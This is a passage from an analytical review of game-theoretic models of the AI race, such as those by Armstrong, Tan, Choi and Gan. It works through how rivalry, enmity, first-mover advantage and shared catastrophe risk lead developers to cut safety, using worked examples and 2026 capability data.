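At first, the hostile rival has no influence, because even with no precautions it could not beat a leader whose safety level is 0.6. Once its distance falls below 0.6, any further progress it makes forces the leader to give up an equal amount of safety. When it has caught up with the near rival, it limits the leader to a safety level of 0.3, so improving relations with the near rival does not help. Halving the hostile rival's enmity would bring the safety level back to 0.6.

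The leader's own enmity does not appear in the formula, so even a leader that did not care who won would choose the same safety level. This is because a rival could overtake it only by being less careful. A well-meaning leader can therefore conclude that it should cut safety to keep a less safe system from arriving first.

A rival keeps the leader from taking full precautions only when it is within reach, meaning that Δj is smaller than ej. Among equally close rivals, the most risk-tolerant one sets the pace. When distances differ, a moderately hostile rival just behind the leader can matter more than a very hostile one further back. The least cautious developer can have this effect without releasing anything, because the threat that it could win is enough to make the leader less careful.

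### How many rivals are within reach

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organization Epoch AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each language model. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 through June 2026, 17 models took the top position and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but often a company was overtaking its own earlier model. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro led in succession. On the scores Epoch AI lists, OpenAI led from April 2025 to June 2026 except for about three weeks in late 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. The seven-week figure therefore exaggerates how often one company overtakes another. Some of these leads were also smaller than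 the margin of error.

The gap between companies is a better measure of reach. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The table uses this rate to convert gaps in points into months for models from eight of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded, based on scores from June 2026.

| Developer and model | Score | Months behind | Safety grade |
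|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | less than 1 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 | C |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 | D+ |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 | D- |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 | D- |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 149.7 | 10 | F |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 11 | F |

The companies with the lowest grades were furthest behind the leader, so if the grades reflect risk tolerance at all, the least cautious developers were not the ones closest to it. The estimates of how many months each company trailed are rough, because the range of plausible scores for each model spans about nine to 12 points.

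Whether a ten-month delay puts a developer out of reach depends on how much time it could save by cutting safety. If dropping all precautions would save T months, a rival L months behind has a Δ of L/T and is within reach if L is less than e × T. If T is 6 and enmity (e) is at its maximum of 1, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are within OpenAI's reach, with Meta right at the edge. If T is 12, every company in the table is. Nobody has measured T. In Gan's model, a laboratory racing at full speed uses a tenth as much computing power for safety research as for capability research, so moving that computing power to capability research would not speed up development much. Skipping tests or releasing a system without waiting for safeguards might save more time.

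Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so the time these models take to catch up with the frontier indicates how long a leader's restraint can keep a capability from spreading. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were four months behind the frontier on average between January and May 2026. The estimate treats an open-weight model as caught up if the older frontier model is not significantly better. If the open-weight model had to score strictly higher, the lag would be six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or almost seven months at the current rate of progress.

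The true lag of open-weight models may be longer. They tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimize more aggressively for the public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the two kinds of benchmark and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A leader that holds a system back can therefore expect others to offer something comparable within a year, and possibly within a few months.

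### When a small lead does not decide the race

Taken literally, the 2013 model predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic should have abandoned almost all precautions. With a gap of about a week, T at six months and enmity (e) at 1, the leader's safety level would be about 0.04. Yet these two companies have the highest safety grades. Lower enmity could explain this, but with such a narrow gap, e would have to be very small to make much difference. A more likely explanation is that a slight lead does not guarantee victory.

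Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add this uncertainty. Their model has two states, which choose safety levels as before, but the higher score no longer wins for certain. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, the winner is a matter of luck, and as m grows without limit, the model turns into the one from 2013. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one and low when researchers still have to search widely for an idea that works.

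The effect is large even in simple cases. The table uses e = 1 and μ = 1. For two states that know they are exactly level, a safety cut of ε raises the probability of winning by ε × m/4 but carries an expected loss of ε/2. The equilibrium safety level is therefore 2/(em), capped at 1.

| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | Risk if nobody's capability is known | Risk if both know they are level |
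|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 62% | 31% | 60% |
| 10 | 73% | 42% | 80% |
| No limit | 100% | 50% | 100% |

When m is 2, cutting safety improves a state's odds of winning so little that neither state does it, even though each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. A close race is therefore dangerous only if a small lead substantially improves the odds of winning.

Decisiveness also affects whether sharing information makes a race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm that learning their own capability never makes states safer. But in their main example, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only when decisiveness, m, is above 6, and are safer below that. When cutting safety becomes less effective, states that know they are level cut it much less, while a weak state that cannot see its rival's capability keeps taking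 risks in the hope of winning. Even in a fully decisive race, openness does little harm in this example, since the formulas from 2013 give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private. The earlier advice to keep capabilities secret in hostile races therefore depends on how decisive the race is, which is hard to observe.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War to illustrate the role of information. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were producing missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States accelerated its program. By 1961, when the United States learned that it was actually ahead, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The satellite Sputnik, by contrast, showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The United States gave its delayed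 satellite program a higher priority and launched its first satellite four months later. These cases fit the model's account of effort better than its account of safety, because they show that the United States worked faster but not whether it worked less carefully.

Their example of decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the British and American governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible. The United States greatly increased its spending, and in 1945 it went ahead with the first test although some physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Rising decisiveness could explain this, but enmity had also risen because the United States had entered the war.

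Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the loser can cause a disaster too. If both states test dangerous systems, overall safety is a weighted average of their safety levels. Each state's own carelessness then harms it less, because part of the outcome depends on its rival. With e = 1, μ = 1, unlimited decisiveness and no information, giving both states equal weight raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 75%. With e = 0.5, the risk rises from zero to 25%. This version seems more realistic for AI, where several companies run powerful systems at the same time, than one in which only the winner can cause a disaster.

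### When a laggard takes a gamble

In the models so far, each side chooses its safety level once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), two states make a new choice in every period. Each can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Their knowledge grows at random through three levels, and at the highest level deployment is completely safe. Waiting can therefore make deployment safer, but the other state may win in the meantime.

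In the 2013 model, when capabilities are public, a smaller gap between rivals never makes the race safer. Stafford and colleagues get the same result when enmity is moderate or when the laggard's technology is too weak to be worth using. In those cases the laggard waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up. But when enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a reasonable chance of working, a gap is more dangerous than a tie, because the laggard would probably lose by waiting and so deploys the best system it has. In one of their examples, every such attempt carries an 11% risk of disaster. If the laggard caught up first, it could deploy an equally powerful system with a 1% risk, because it would understand the technology better.

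The results differ because a rival that cannot profitably overtake the leader does no harm in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, while in the model of Stafford and colleagues a state can cause the disaster even while it is losing. The leader may also deploy earlier than it would like, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In the example with unequal enmity, the hostile rival that was 0.9 behind had no effect on the leader, but in the model of Stafford and colleagues it would be a danger if its technology were good enough for a gamble. The danger from companies at the bottom of the capability table therefore depends on how much they could gain or damage with the systems they already have, even if they are too far behind to overtake anyone soon.

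Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead and the most powerful version starts out very risky. If deploying it would cause a disaster 22% of the time, both states hold back while the gap lasts and use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. With Stafford and colleagues' parameters, the overall risk is about 4%. If researchers reduce the danger of the powerful version to 16%, both states deploy it immediately, and the overall risk rises to about 17%. Further improvements then lower the overall risk. The effect is milder in the threshold model, where faster safety research does not lower the risk at release.

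Stafford and colleagues point out that other countries could reduce the danger from a hostile laggard by helping it catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They are wary of both, because the same change in the gap between the two rivals can raise or lower the risk, depending on enmity and how capable the laggard is. They think reducing enmity may be more effective. In their model, greater enmity either raises the lowest achievable risk or leaves it unchanged.

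## Racing for a prize at an expected loss

In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a laggard gambles on an unsafe system because it would probably lose if it waited. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds a similar pressure on two evenly matched developers. Either may rush to deploy a system even though it expects a loss from doing so.

### Why the size of the disaster drops out

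Each developer in Tan's model can deploy AGI at a cost of I. The system is safe with probability π, in which case it is worth V. Otherwise it causes a shared disaster that costs each developer D. The first to deploy is the leader and gets 1 − S of the prize, while the follower gets S. Their expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The follower deploys nothing but suffers the same disaster. The term (1 − π)D therefore appears in both payoffs and cancels when a developer compares them. Leading is better than following if V is above the preemption threshold,

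V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The disaster still matters for whether the leader makes a profit. It breaks even only if V reaches

V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

When V lies between the two thresholds, a developer prefers leading to following but expects to lose either way. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". The table shows how the region grows with D if S = 0, π = 0.8 and I = 100. The last column gives the value at which deployment would benefit the two developers taken together. This value is higher because it counts the harm to both.

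| Cost of disaster, D | Leading beats following (V_P) | Leader breaks even (V_S) | Both together break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 125 | 375 | 625 |
| 5,000 | 125 | 1,375 | 2,625 |

Suppose that V is 200 and D is 1,000. The leader expects to gain 160 from the prize, lose 200 from a possible disaster and pay 100 to deploy, for a total of −140. The follower expects −200. A developer that must choose between these outcomes deploys, and multiplying the loss from disaster by five does not change that decision.

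Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike survives, so waiting is worth about zero, and a strike is worthwhile only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal. With the same numbers, this threshold is 375, and it rises as war becomes more destructive. The formula is the one for V_S with S set to zero, so the only difference between the two situations is that the rival of a side that waits also waits in the nuclear case but deploys in the AGI case.

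Tan also concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, because it would only raise developers' estimates of D. But such a disaster would probably also lower their estimates of π. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the preemption threshold would double to 250, because a system that is more likely to fail is less likely to win the prize.

### A developer that thinks its rival is less safe

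The cancellation is exact only if both systems are equally safe. Suppose that a developer believes its own system to be safe with probability π_self and its rival's with probability π_rival. If S is zero, leading is better than following by

π_self × V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium, the harm a developer expects to prevent by deploying before a more dangerous rival. With π_self at 0.8, π_rival at 0.75 and D at 1,000, the premium is 50 and the preemption threshold drops from 125 to 62.5. If D is 2,000, the threshold is zero, so the developer would deploy a system with no commercial value to keep its rival from going first.

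A greater fear of disaster now makes this developer act sooner, but it has the opposite effect if the developer thinks its rival is safer. With π_rival at 0.85 and D at 1,000, the threshold rises to 187.5, and a larger D raises it further.

Both developers can believe that their own system is safer, although at most one of them can be right. If the systems are equally safe and V is 100, a developer expects −220 from deploying first and −200 from following. A developer that deploys first out of mistaken confidence therefore does 20 worse in expectation and brings the risk forward for everyone. Tan thinks the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI have all justified taking part in the race by saying they believe they are safer than their rivals. This description fits OpenAI's Sam Altman less well than the other two, because the argument Tan attributes to him is partly about keeping AGI out of authoritarian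 hands.

### What becomes of risk tolerance

If D cancels, a developer that dreads disaster has the same preemption threshold as one that hardly minds it. Tan assumes that both developers have the same D and leaves differences to future research. But the cancellation does not depend on this assumption, because each developer's own D appears in both payoffs it compares. The shared threshold seems to contradict the claim that the most risk-tolerant developer sets the pace.

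The earlier formula for risk tolerance helps to reconcile the two. It values coming first at 100, coming second at 100S and a disaster at −L, and leaves out the chance that the rival's system fails. Now suppose that the rival is certain to release if the developer holds back, and that the rival's system causes a shared disaster with probability q. Holding back is then worth (1 − q) × 100S − qL, and the developer's risk tolerance becomes

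(100 − 100S(1 − q) + qL) / (100 + L).

The table uses S = 0.6 and compares the cautious developer from the earlier example with one that would mind a disaster ten times as much.

| Risk of the rival's system, q | Tolerance if L = 100 | Tolerance if L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 4% |
| 10% | 28% | 13% |
| 30% | 44% | 33% |
| 50% | 60% | 52% |

As long as coming second is worth less than coming first, the tolerance is always higher than q. A developer that expects a rival to take a 30% risk will therefore take a 30% risk itself, however much it fears a disaster. The least cautious developer still sets the pace in this version, but by raising the others' tolerance. Differences in how much developers fear disaster have a large effect when the rival is safe but very little when it is reckless.

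*Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) reaches a related result in a model where players choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Tighter restrictions make a catastrophe less likely but leave the technology less powerful in the contest that follows. In any equilibrium where nobody randomizes, all players choose the same restrictions, even if they weigh victory against catastrophe differently. Similar safety practices are therefore weak evidence that rivals have similar attitudes to risk.

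### Does the rival deploy at once?

Tan compares leading only with following, which implies that the rival deploys at once if a developer waits. But both developers could wait. When V is 200 and D is 1,000, mutual waiting is worth zero, which is better than −140 or −200. A developer that is sure its rival will wait therefore waits too, so mutual waiting is a Nash equilibrium throughout the suicide region, as mutual care is in the assurance game.

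Let a be the probability that the rival deploys if the developer waits. With S at zero, deploying is better than waiting if V exceeds

(I + (1 − a)(1 − π)D) / π.

| Chance that the rival deploys, a | Threshold if D = 1,000 | Threshold if D = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 125 | 125 |
| 90% | 150 | 250 |
| 50% | 250 | 750 |
| 0% | 375 | 1,375 |

The size of the disaster affects the threshold in every row but the first. If there is even a 10% chance that the rival will wait, the larger disaster raises the threshold by 100. At a V of 200 and a D of 1,000, a developer deploys only if it thinks the rival is more than 70% likely to do so. Additional rivals make it more likely that at least one will deploy. If each has a 30% chance of deploying, independently of the others, a developer with one rival waits, but a developer with four rivals deploys because the chance that at least one of them will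 do so is 76%.

Waiting is also more attractive if safety research continues in the meantime. Tan includes such research in the model, with the risk of disaster falling exponentially over time, but derives the thresholds from the payoffs at a single moment. If the risk falls by 39% a year, the rate used in the threshold model, two more years would reduce it from 20% to 7.4% and turn the leader's expected loss of 140 into an expected gain of 12. Even if the rival's system still carried the full 20% risk, waiting two years would be better for the leader unless the rival were more than 72% likely to deploy in that time.

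But falling risk is also the best argument for Tan's assumption. If the risk starts at 100% and falls at this rate, deployment breaks even after 5.0 years, when the risk has reached 8.3%. Each developer can work this out and expects the other to deploy then, so each would rather deploy slightly earlier at a small loss than follow and lose 83. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date, back to 1.4 years, when the risk is 50% and leading is no better than following. Both developers then expect to lose 500.

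This unraveling follows the usual logic of preemption and depends on three conditions. The system must eventually become worth deploying, since otherwise there is no final date from which to reason backward. A developer must be able to deploy before its rival notices and responds. The follower's share must be small. With V at 200, a share of 25% is enough to stop the unraveling, because leading would then never be better than following.

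It therefore matters a great deal whether rivals can observe each other. Tan accepts that if monitoring reliably shows that a rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader can ignore V_P and wait for V_S. But monitoring could also make a laggard panic when it sees that the leader is about to deploy. A 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the cost of disaster exceeds the first-mover advantage. Tan replies that this describes the situation before a race begins, whereas a developer already in a race has to assume that its rival is accelerating. But Fudenberg and Koh also model a race in progress, and their firms still want to stop together when the risk is high enough. Restraint therefore depends mainly on how much each developer can see and how quickly it can react, whether or not the race has begun.

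### How much the second developer gets

Tan sets the second-mover share close to zero because the first AGI is expected to let its owner dominate every military and economic field. Raising this share barely changes the width of the suicide region at first, but a large enough share eliminates it. The table uses π = 0.8, I = 100 and D = 1,000.

| Second-mover share, S | V_P | V_S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 375 |
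| 0.2 | 208 | 469 |
| 0.3 | 313 | 536 |
| 0.4 | 625 | 625 |

The region disappears at a share of 40%, where a developer that prefers leading to following no longer expects a loss. If D is 5,000, it disappears only at almost 48%. So a developer in Tan's model can have an incentive to race at an expected loss even when the runner-up does fairly well.

Developers of today's AI products probably benefit from being early, for several reasons. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, point out that prompts and corrections from users help a company improve its model, which attracts more users. A company with a better internal model can also use it to program the next one faster. Customers may hesitate to switch once an AI agent has learned their habits and become part of their work. The rising cost of frontier models also favors early developers, because it reduces the number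 of companies a market can support.

The strength of these effects is less clear. Choi and colleagues cite Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the data advantage is weaker if rivals can get the same data or if extra data soon stops improving the model. The frequent lead changes and short open-weight lags described earlier also suggest that a technical lead is hard to keep. Switching costs could still protect a company's revenue after its model falls behind, so the technical gap is an incomplete measure of S.

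Revenue would be a more direct measure, since it shows how much later entrants earn compared with the first, but only in the market for current systems. Large revenues for latecomers would be evidence against a share near zero only if AGI turned out to be a product that several companies can sell. If AGI let its first owner shut out everyone else, current market shares would be little guide to S. Faced with this uncertainty, Tan assumes a value near zero, and Choi and colleagues let the early entrant's share of the later market range from 50% to 100%.

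### Letting a rival make the mistake

Choi and colleagues, unlike Tan, study a case in which one firm's failure does not hurt its rival. An unsafe system harms society, and the firm that released it pays for part of the harm. That firm can also withdraw the system before it does further damage. A firm that waits avoids the loss and may learn from its rival's experience.

The model has two firms and two periods. A safe system earns 1 per period if one firm has the whole market, and an unsafe one costs its owner L in liability. Each firm can release its system in the first period, or test it and decide in the second whether to release. If only one firm releases early and its system is safe, that firm keeps a share k of the market when the other enters. If both release at the same time, each gets half the market, with half the profit or half the loss.

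Suppose that L is 1, the two periods count equally and each system is unsafe with a probability of 55%. A firm that releases alone then expects to lose 0.10 in the first period. Suppose also that tests catch every unsafe system. An early release then provides no useful information, and the firms would earn most in total if both waited. But an early release can still benefit one of them at the other's expense. Its gain is

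(probability that both systems are safe) × (k − 1/2).

Only the case where both are safe counts, because otherwise the two firms never share the second-period market. If this gain is above 0.10, each firm releases early whatever the other does. If it is below 0.05, both wait. Between these values, each firm releases early only if it expects the other to, because two firms that release together split the first-period loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out.

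| Early entrant's later share, k | Unrelated systems | Systems with identical flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Gain 0.02, both wait | Gain 0.05, both wait |
| 70% | Gain 0.04, both wait | Gain 0.09, depends on expectations |
| 90% | Gain 0.08, depends on expectations | Gain 0.18, both race |

In the top right cell, the unrounded gain is 0.045, just below the limit. Similar technology encourages racing because it makes it more likely that both systems are safe. Both are safe 20% of the time if the systems are unrelated and 45% of the time if they have identical flaws. A firm is therefore more likely to face a competitor later, which gives it more reason to secure customers now.

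The bottom right cell is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns 0.175 if both race and 0.225 if both wait, but a firm that waits alone earns 0.045. The firms lose money in the first period and make it back in the second, so unlike Tan's developers, they do not race at an overall loss.

Similar technology can also have the opposite effect when testing is poor. Suppose both systems have identical flaws, the probability of danger is 60%, k is 60% and tests catch only 80% of unsafe systems. Because the flaws are identical, one firm's release reveals whether the other's system is safe. If both firms release early, each earns 0.10, and if both wait, each earns 0.092. If only one releases early, it earns 0.04 and the firm that waits earns 0.16. Each firm would prefer the other to release first, so both wait. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, because the firms' combined profit would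 be higher if at least one of them released early.

In this model, unlike in Tan's, a higher probability of danger deters firms from racing. Setting aside races that start only from fear of missing out, a race at a 55% probability of danger requires k to be above 61% when L is 1 and the periods are weighted equally. At 65%, k must be above 93%. Above 67% there is no such race, and above 73% the firms would not release early even if they could coordinate.

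The difference comes from who bears the loss. A developer can learn from a rival's mistake only if the developer survives it. It could plausibly survive a rival's chatbot giving harmful advice or criminals exploiting a flaw in a rival's system, though both can be serious, but not a loss of control that harms everyone. The same companies could therefore wait for each other to try out a risky product but race toward a more dangerous system. The incentive to wait is also weak if developers believe their own tests are already conclusive, because they then expect to learn nothing from a rival's release.

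### When reaching AGI is worth less than nothing

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, consider how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the probability of doom. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and doom becomes more likely once AGI arrives. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms keep racing.

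A small example, which is not their model, shows how this can happen. Let n identical firms each choose the share x of their resources that goes into speed, with the rest going into safety. A firm's chance of winning is proportional to its spending on speed, and the winner's system causes a disaster with probability

d = 20% × √x.

The winner gets a payoff of 1 if its AGI is safe, but every firm gets −9 if there is a disaster. Achieving AGI therefore has a positive expected value only if the probability of disaster, d, is below 10%.

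Consider a firm that raises x by 1%. Its chance of winning rises by 1% × (1/n)(1 − 1/n), and winning instead of losing is worth 1 − d to it, because the disaster term cancels as it does in Tan's model. The risk of its own system rises by half a percent of d. This matters with a probability of 1/n and costs 10 per unit of risk, since a disaster destroys the prize and adds a loss of 9. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

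(1 − 1/n)(1 − d) = 5d, or d = (n − 1)/(6n − 1).

| Firms | Share spent on speed | Risk of disaster | Expected value if the firm wins | Expected value if a rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 9.1% | +0.09 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 35% | 11.8% | −0.18 | −1.06 |
| 5 | 48% | 13.8% | −0.38 | −1.24 |
| 10 | 58% | 15.3% | −0.53 | −1.37 |

With two firms, the winner still expects a gain. With three, it expects a loss, but a much smaller one than if a rival won. Quitting would not help, because a firm that spent nothing on speed would get the value in the last column for certain. Dziuda explains racing at a loss the same way in an article published by UChicago Harris (2026), arguing that firms may as well try to win because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part.

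The example shows that adding a rival can make firms prefer no AGI at all, even though each still wants to stay in the race. It gives no reason to think that the real limit is between two and three companies, because the critical number depends heavily on the inputs. If a disaster meant a loss of 3 instead of 9, a firm could accept a risk of up to 25%, and if safety spending were more effective, the firms would choose a lower risk.

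In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make the race safer when there are few firms, because the firms can spend more on both safety and capability. An argument about the number of developers therefore does not automatically apply to the resources each one has, or vice versa.

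The model could also explain why company leaders warn about catastrophic AI while spending billions to build it. A firm that expects to lose from the race would welcome a rule that slowed everyone, but would still race without one. For this reason, Bueno de Mesquita suggests that calls for regulation need not be purely public-spirited. A firm that believes it is safer than its rivals could behave the same way, so we cannot infer the motive from the behavior alone.

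### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Gan asks how much safer an extra month of development would have to make the world before a laboratory accepted the delay. He measures the gain in safety as the reduction in cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly hazard rates. The aim is to separate the incentive to win the prize from the effect of bearing only part of the danger.

In the baseline case with three laboratories, arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25% to a laboratory because it discounts future income by that much each month. The earlier arrival also improves its chance of winning the commercial prize, which is worth another 2.5%, for a total private gain of 2.75%. The laboratory weighs this gain against only its own third of the combined harm that its speed does to the three. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the hazard by at least three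 times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

Under a common rule, the laboratories arrive together, so speed no longer improves anyone's chance of winning. The rule also accounts for the harm to all of them. The required reduction is then only 0.25%. The table also shows the results when only one of the two forces is present. The 37 months in the third row come from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Forces at work | Required cut in hazard per month of delay | Computing power for capability research | Months to the end of the takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
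|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize and shared danger | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Shared danger only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Prize only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The share of the extra risk that comes from the prize depends on which force is removed first. Removing the competition for the prize first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the 6% under the common rule. If the laboratories already count the full harm, removing the prize lowers the probability from 33% to 6%, or 39% of the total gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. Neither force alone produces close to the full speed, because each multiplies the effect of the other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the harm needs a reduction in hazard three times as large to offset any private gain, including the gain from the prize.

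The result is sensitive to the assumed danger. The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan repeats the calculation with a probability of 25%.

| Share of the extra risk due to the prize | Catastrophe probability of 75% at full speed | Catastrophe probability of 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Prize removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Prize removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

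At the lower figure, shared danger explains more of the gap than the prize does on average. The gap is also smaller, at 21 percentage points instead of 69.

These percentages are not evidence that being first is valuable, because Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research and then calculates how strong the competition for the prize must be to make them do so. The same assumed behavior fits two very different first-mover advantages. In the baseline, a one-year head start has to multiply a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. With the 25% probability of catastrophe, the same formula implies that the head start improves the odds by only about 12%, because a weaker incentive is enough to produce the same speed when there is less danger.

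The strength of the advantage still greatly affects what the laboratories do. If the prize depended half as much on arrival dates as in the baseline, they would use 8% of their computing power for capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. If it depended twice as much on arrival dates, they would use 95%, the most the model allows, and the probability would be 81%. The number of laboratories has a similarly large effect. Two laboratories would use 11% for capability research, with a 53% probability of catastrophe, while four would use the maximum of 95%.

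In Gan's model, a catastrophe wipes out what a laboratory owns but leaves it with zero, not a negative amount, so the laboratories do not race at an expected loss in Tan's sense. After allowing for survival and delay, each can still expect only about 30% of what it would get under the common rule. Whether a developer's expected payoff is positive or negative therefore depends partly on whether it counts harm beyond the loss of its own business, but it can have an incentive to outrun its rivals either way.

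## When rivals can stop together without a government

In an assurance game, rivals can stop together without anyone enforcing it. Whether they do depends partly on how well they can observe each other and how much they trust each other.

### Mutual restraint between two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out a simple case. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated program. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same program, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either country accelerates, both suffer a cost c. Accelerating alone therefore adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected prize, and mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium if

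c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

Abraham and colleagues summarize this as the cost exceeding the first-mover advantage, but the exact condition is easier to meet. Since x cannot be negative, a cost above half of A − B is always enough. The table uses A = 100, B = 20 and x = 25%, so accelerating alone is worth 20 before subtracting the cost.

| Payoff to a country | c = 10 | c = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
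| It accelerates alone | 70 | 30 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 30 | −10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma at a cost of 10 and an assurance game at a cost of 50. Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both columns, because a country whose rival accelerates suffers the cost whatever it does, so the cost cancels as in Tan's model. At a cost of 50, a country does best to hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do the same. At a cost of 200, that threshold falls to 10%.

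Restraint is easier if the countries choose repeatedly and can respond to each other. Suppose that AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p, and that both countries accelerate permanently once either has done so. If speed brings no extra revenue before AGI arrives, the first to accelerate has better odds for only one round but makes the cost c certain. Restraint is then stable if

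c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

With p at 80%, the limit falls from 20 to 4, so a cost of 10 is enough to deter both countries. If accelerating alone also brought in 5 in extra revenue that round, the limit would be 8. But deterrence only works here if each country notices within a round that the other has accelerated.

### Whether racing serves a country's own interest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the stronger claim that racing to AGI is against even the likely winner's interests. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a player's payoff is 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They then revise two of these payoffs.

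They lower the payoff from mutual racing to 1 because racing adds dangers that would remain even if AI systems reliably did what their developers intended. A country could misuse such a system, for example, or attack a rival that was about to build one. Preventing either takes legislation and diplomacy, which are hard to speed up. Racing also undermines safety research. A test that reveals a dangerous system is of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping, and if development is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems.

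They lower the payoff from racing alone to 3 because the first AGI might not bring a decisive strategic advantage. The winner might need a lead of many generations instead of one, and rivals could shrink the lead by stealing the model or sabotaging data centers.

Racing alone now has the same payoff as mutual restraint, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But under these payoffs a country still has no reason to hold back. Racing does equally well against a careful rival and better against a racing one, so any chance that the rival races makes racing the better choice. The revised payoffs also reflect the danger unevenly. A lone racer creates danger too, which should push the payoff from racing alone below 3 and produce an assurance game. But a country that holds back while its rival races faces the same danger, so its payoff should fall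 below 0, and racing may still be the best reply to racing.

Their case therefore depends heavily on the argument that one country's restraint makes the other's more likely. Suppose a rival has a 20% chance of holding back if a country races. With the revised payoffs, racing is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and holding back is worth three times the probability that the rival does too. Holding back is therefore better if it raises that probability above about 47%.

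Supporters of racing can reply that a determined rival is hard to influence, so most of the danger exists either way, and racing mainly reduces the chance that the rival wins. They also argue that safety researchers need the most advanced systems to study and to use as assistants, so a slowdown would delay safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that if countries cannot agree to cooperate and AGI would bring a decisive advantage, racing is one of the few ways left to protect national security. They therefore want agreements that countries can verify and enforce.

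### Pacing along a safety threshold

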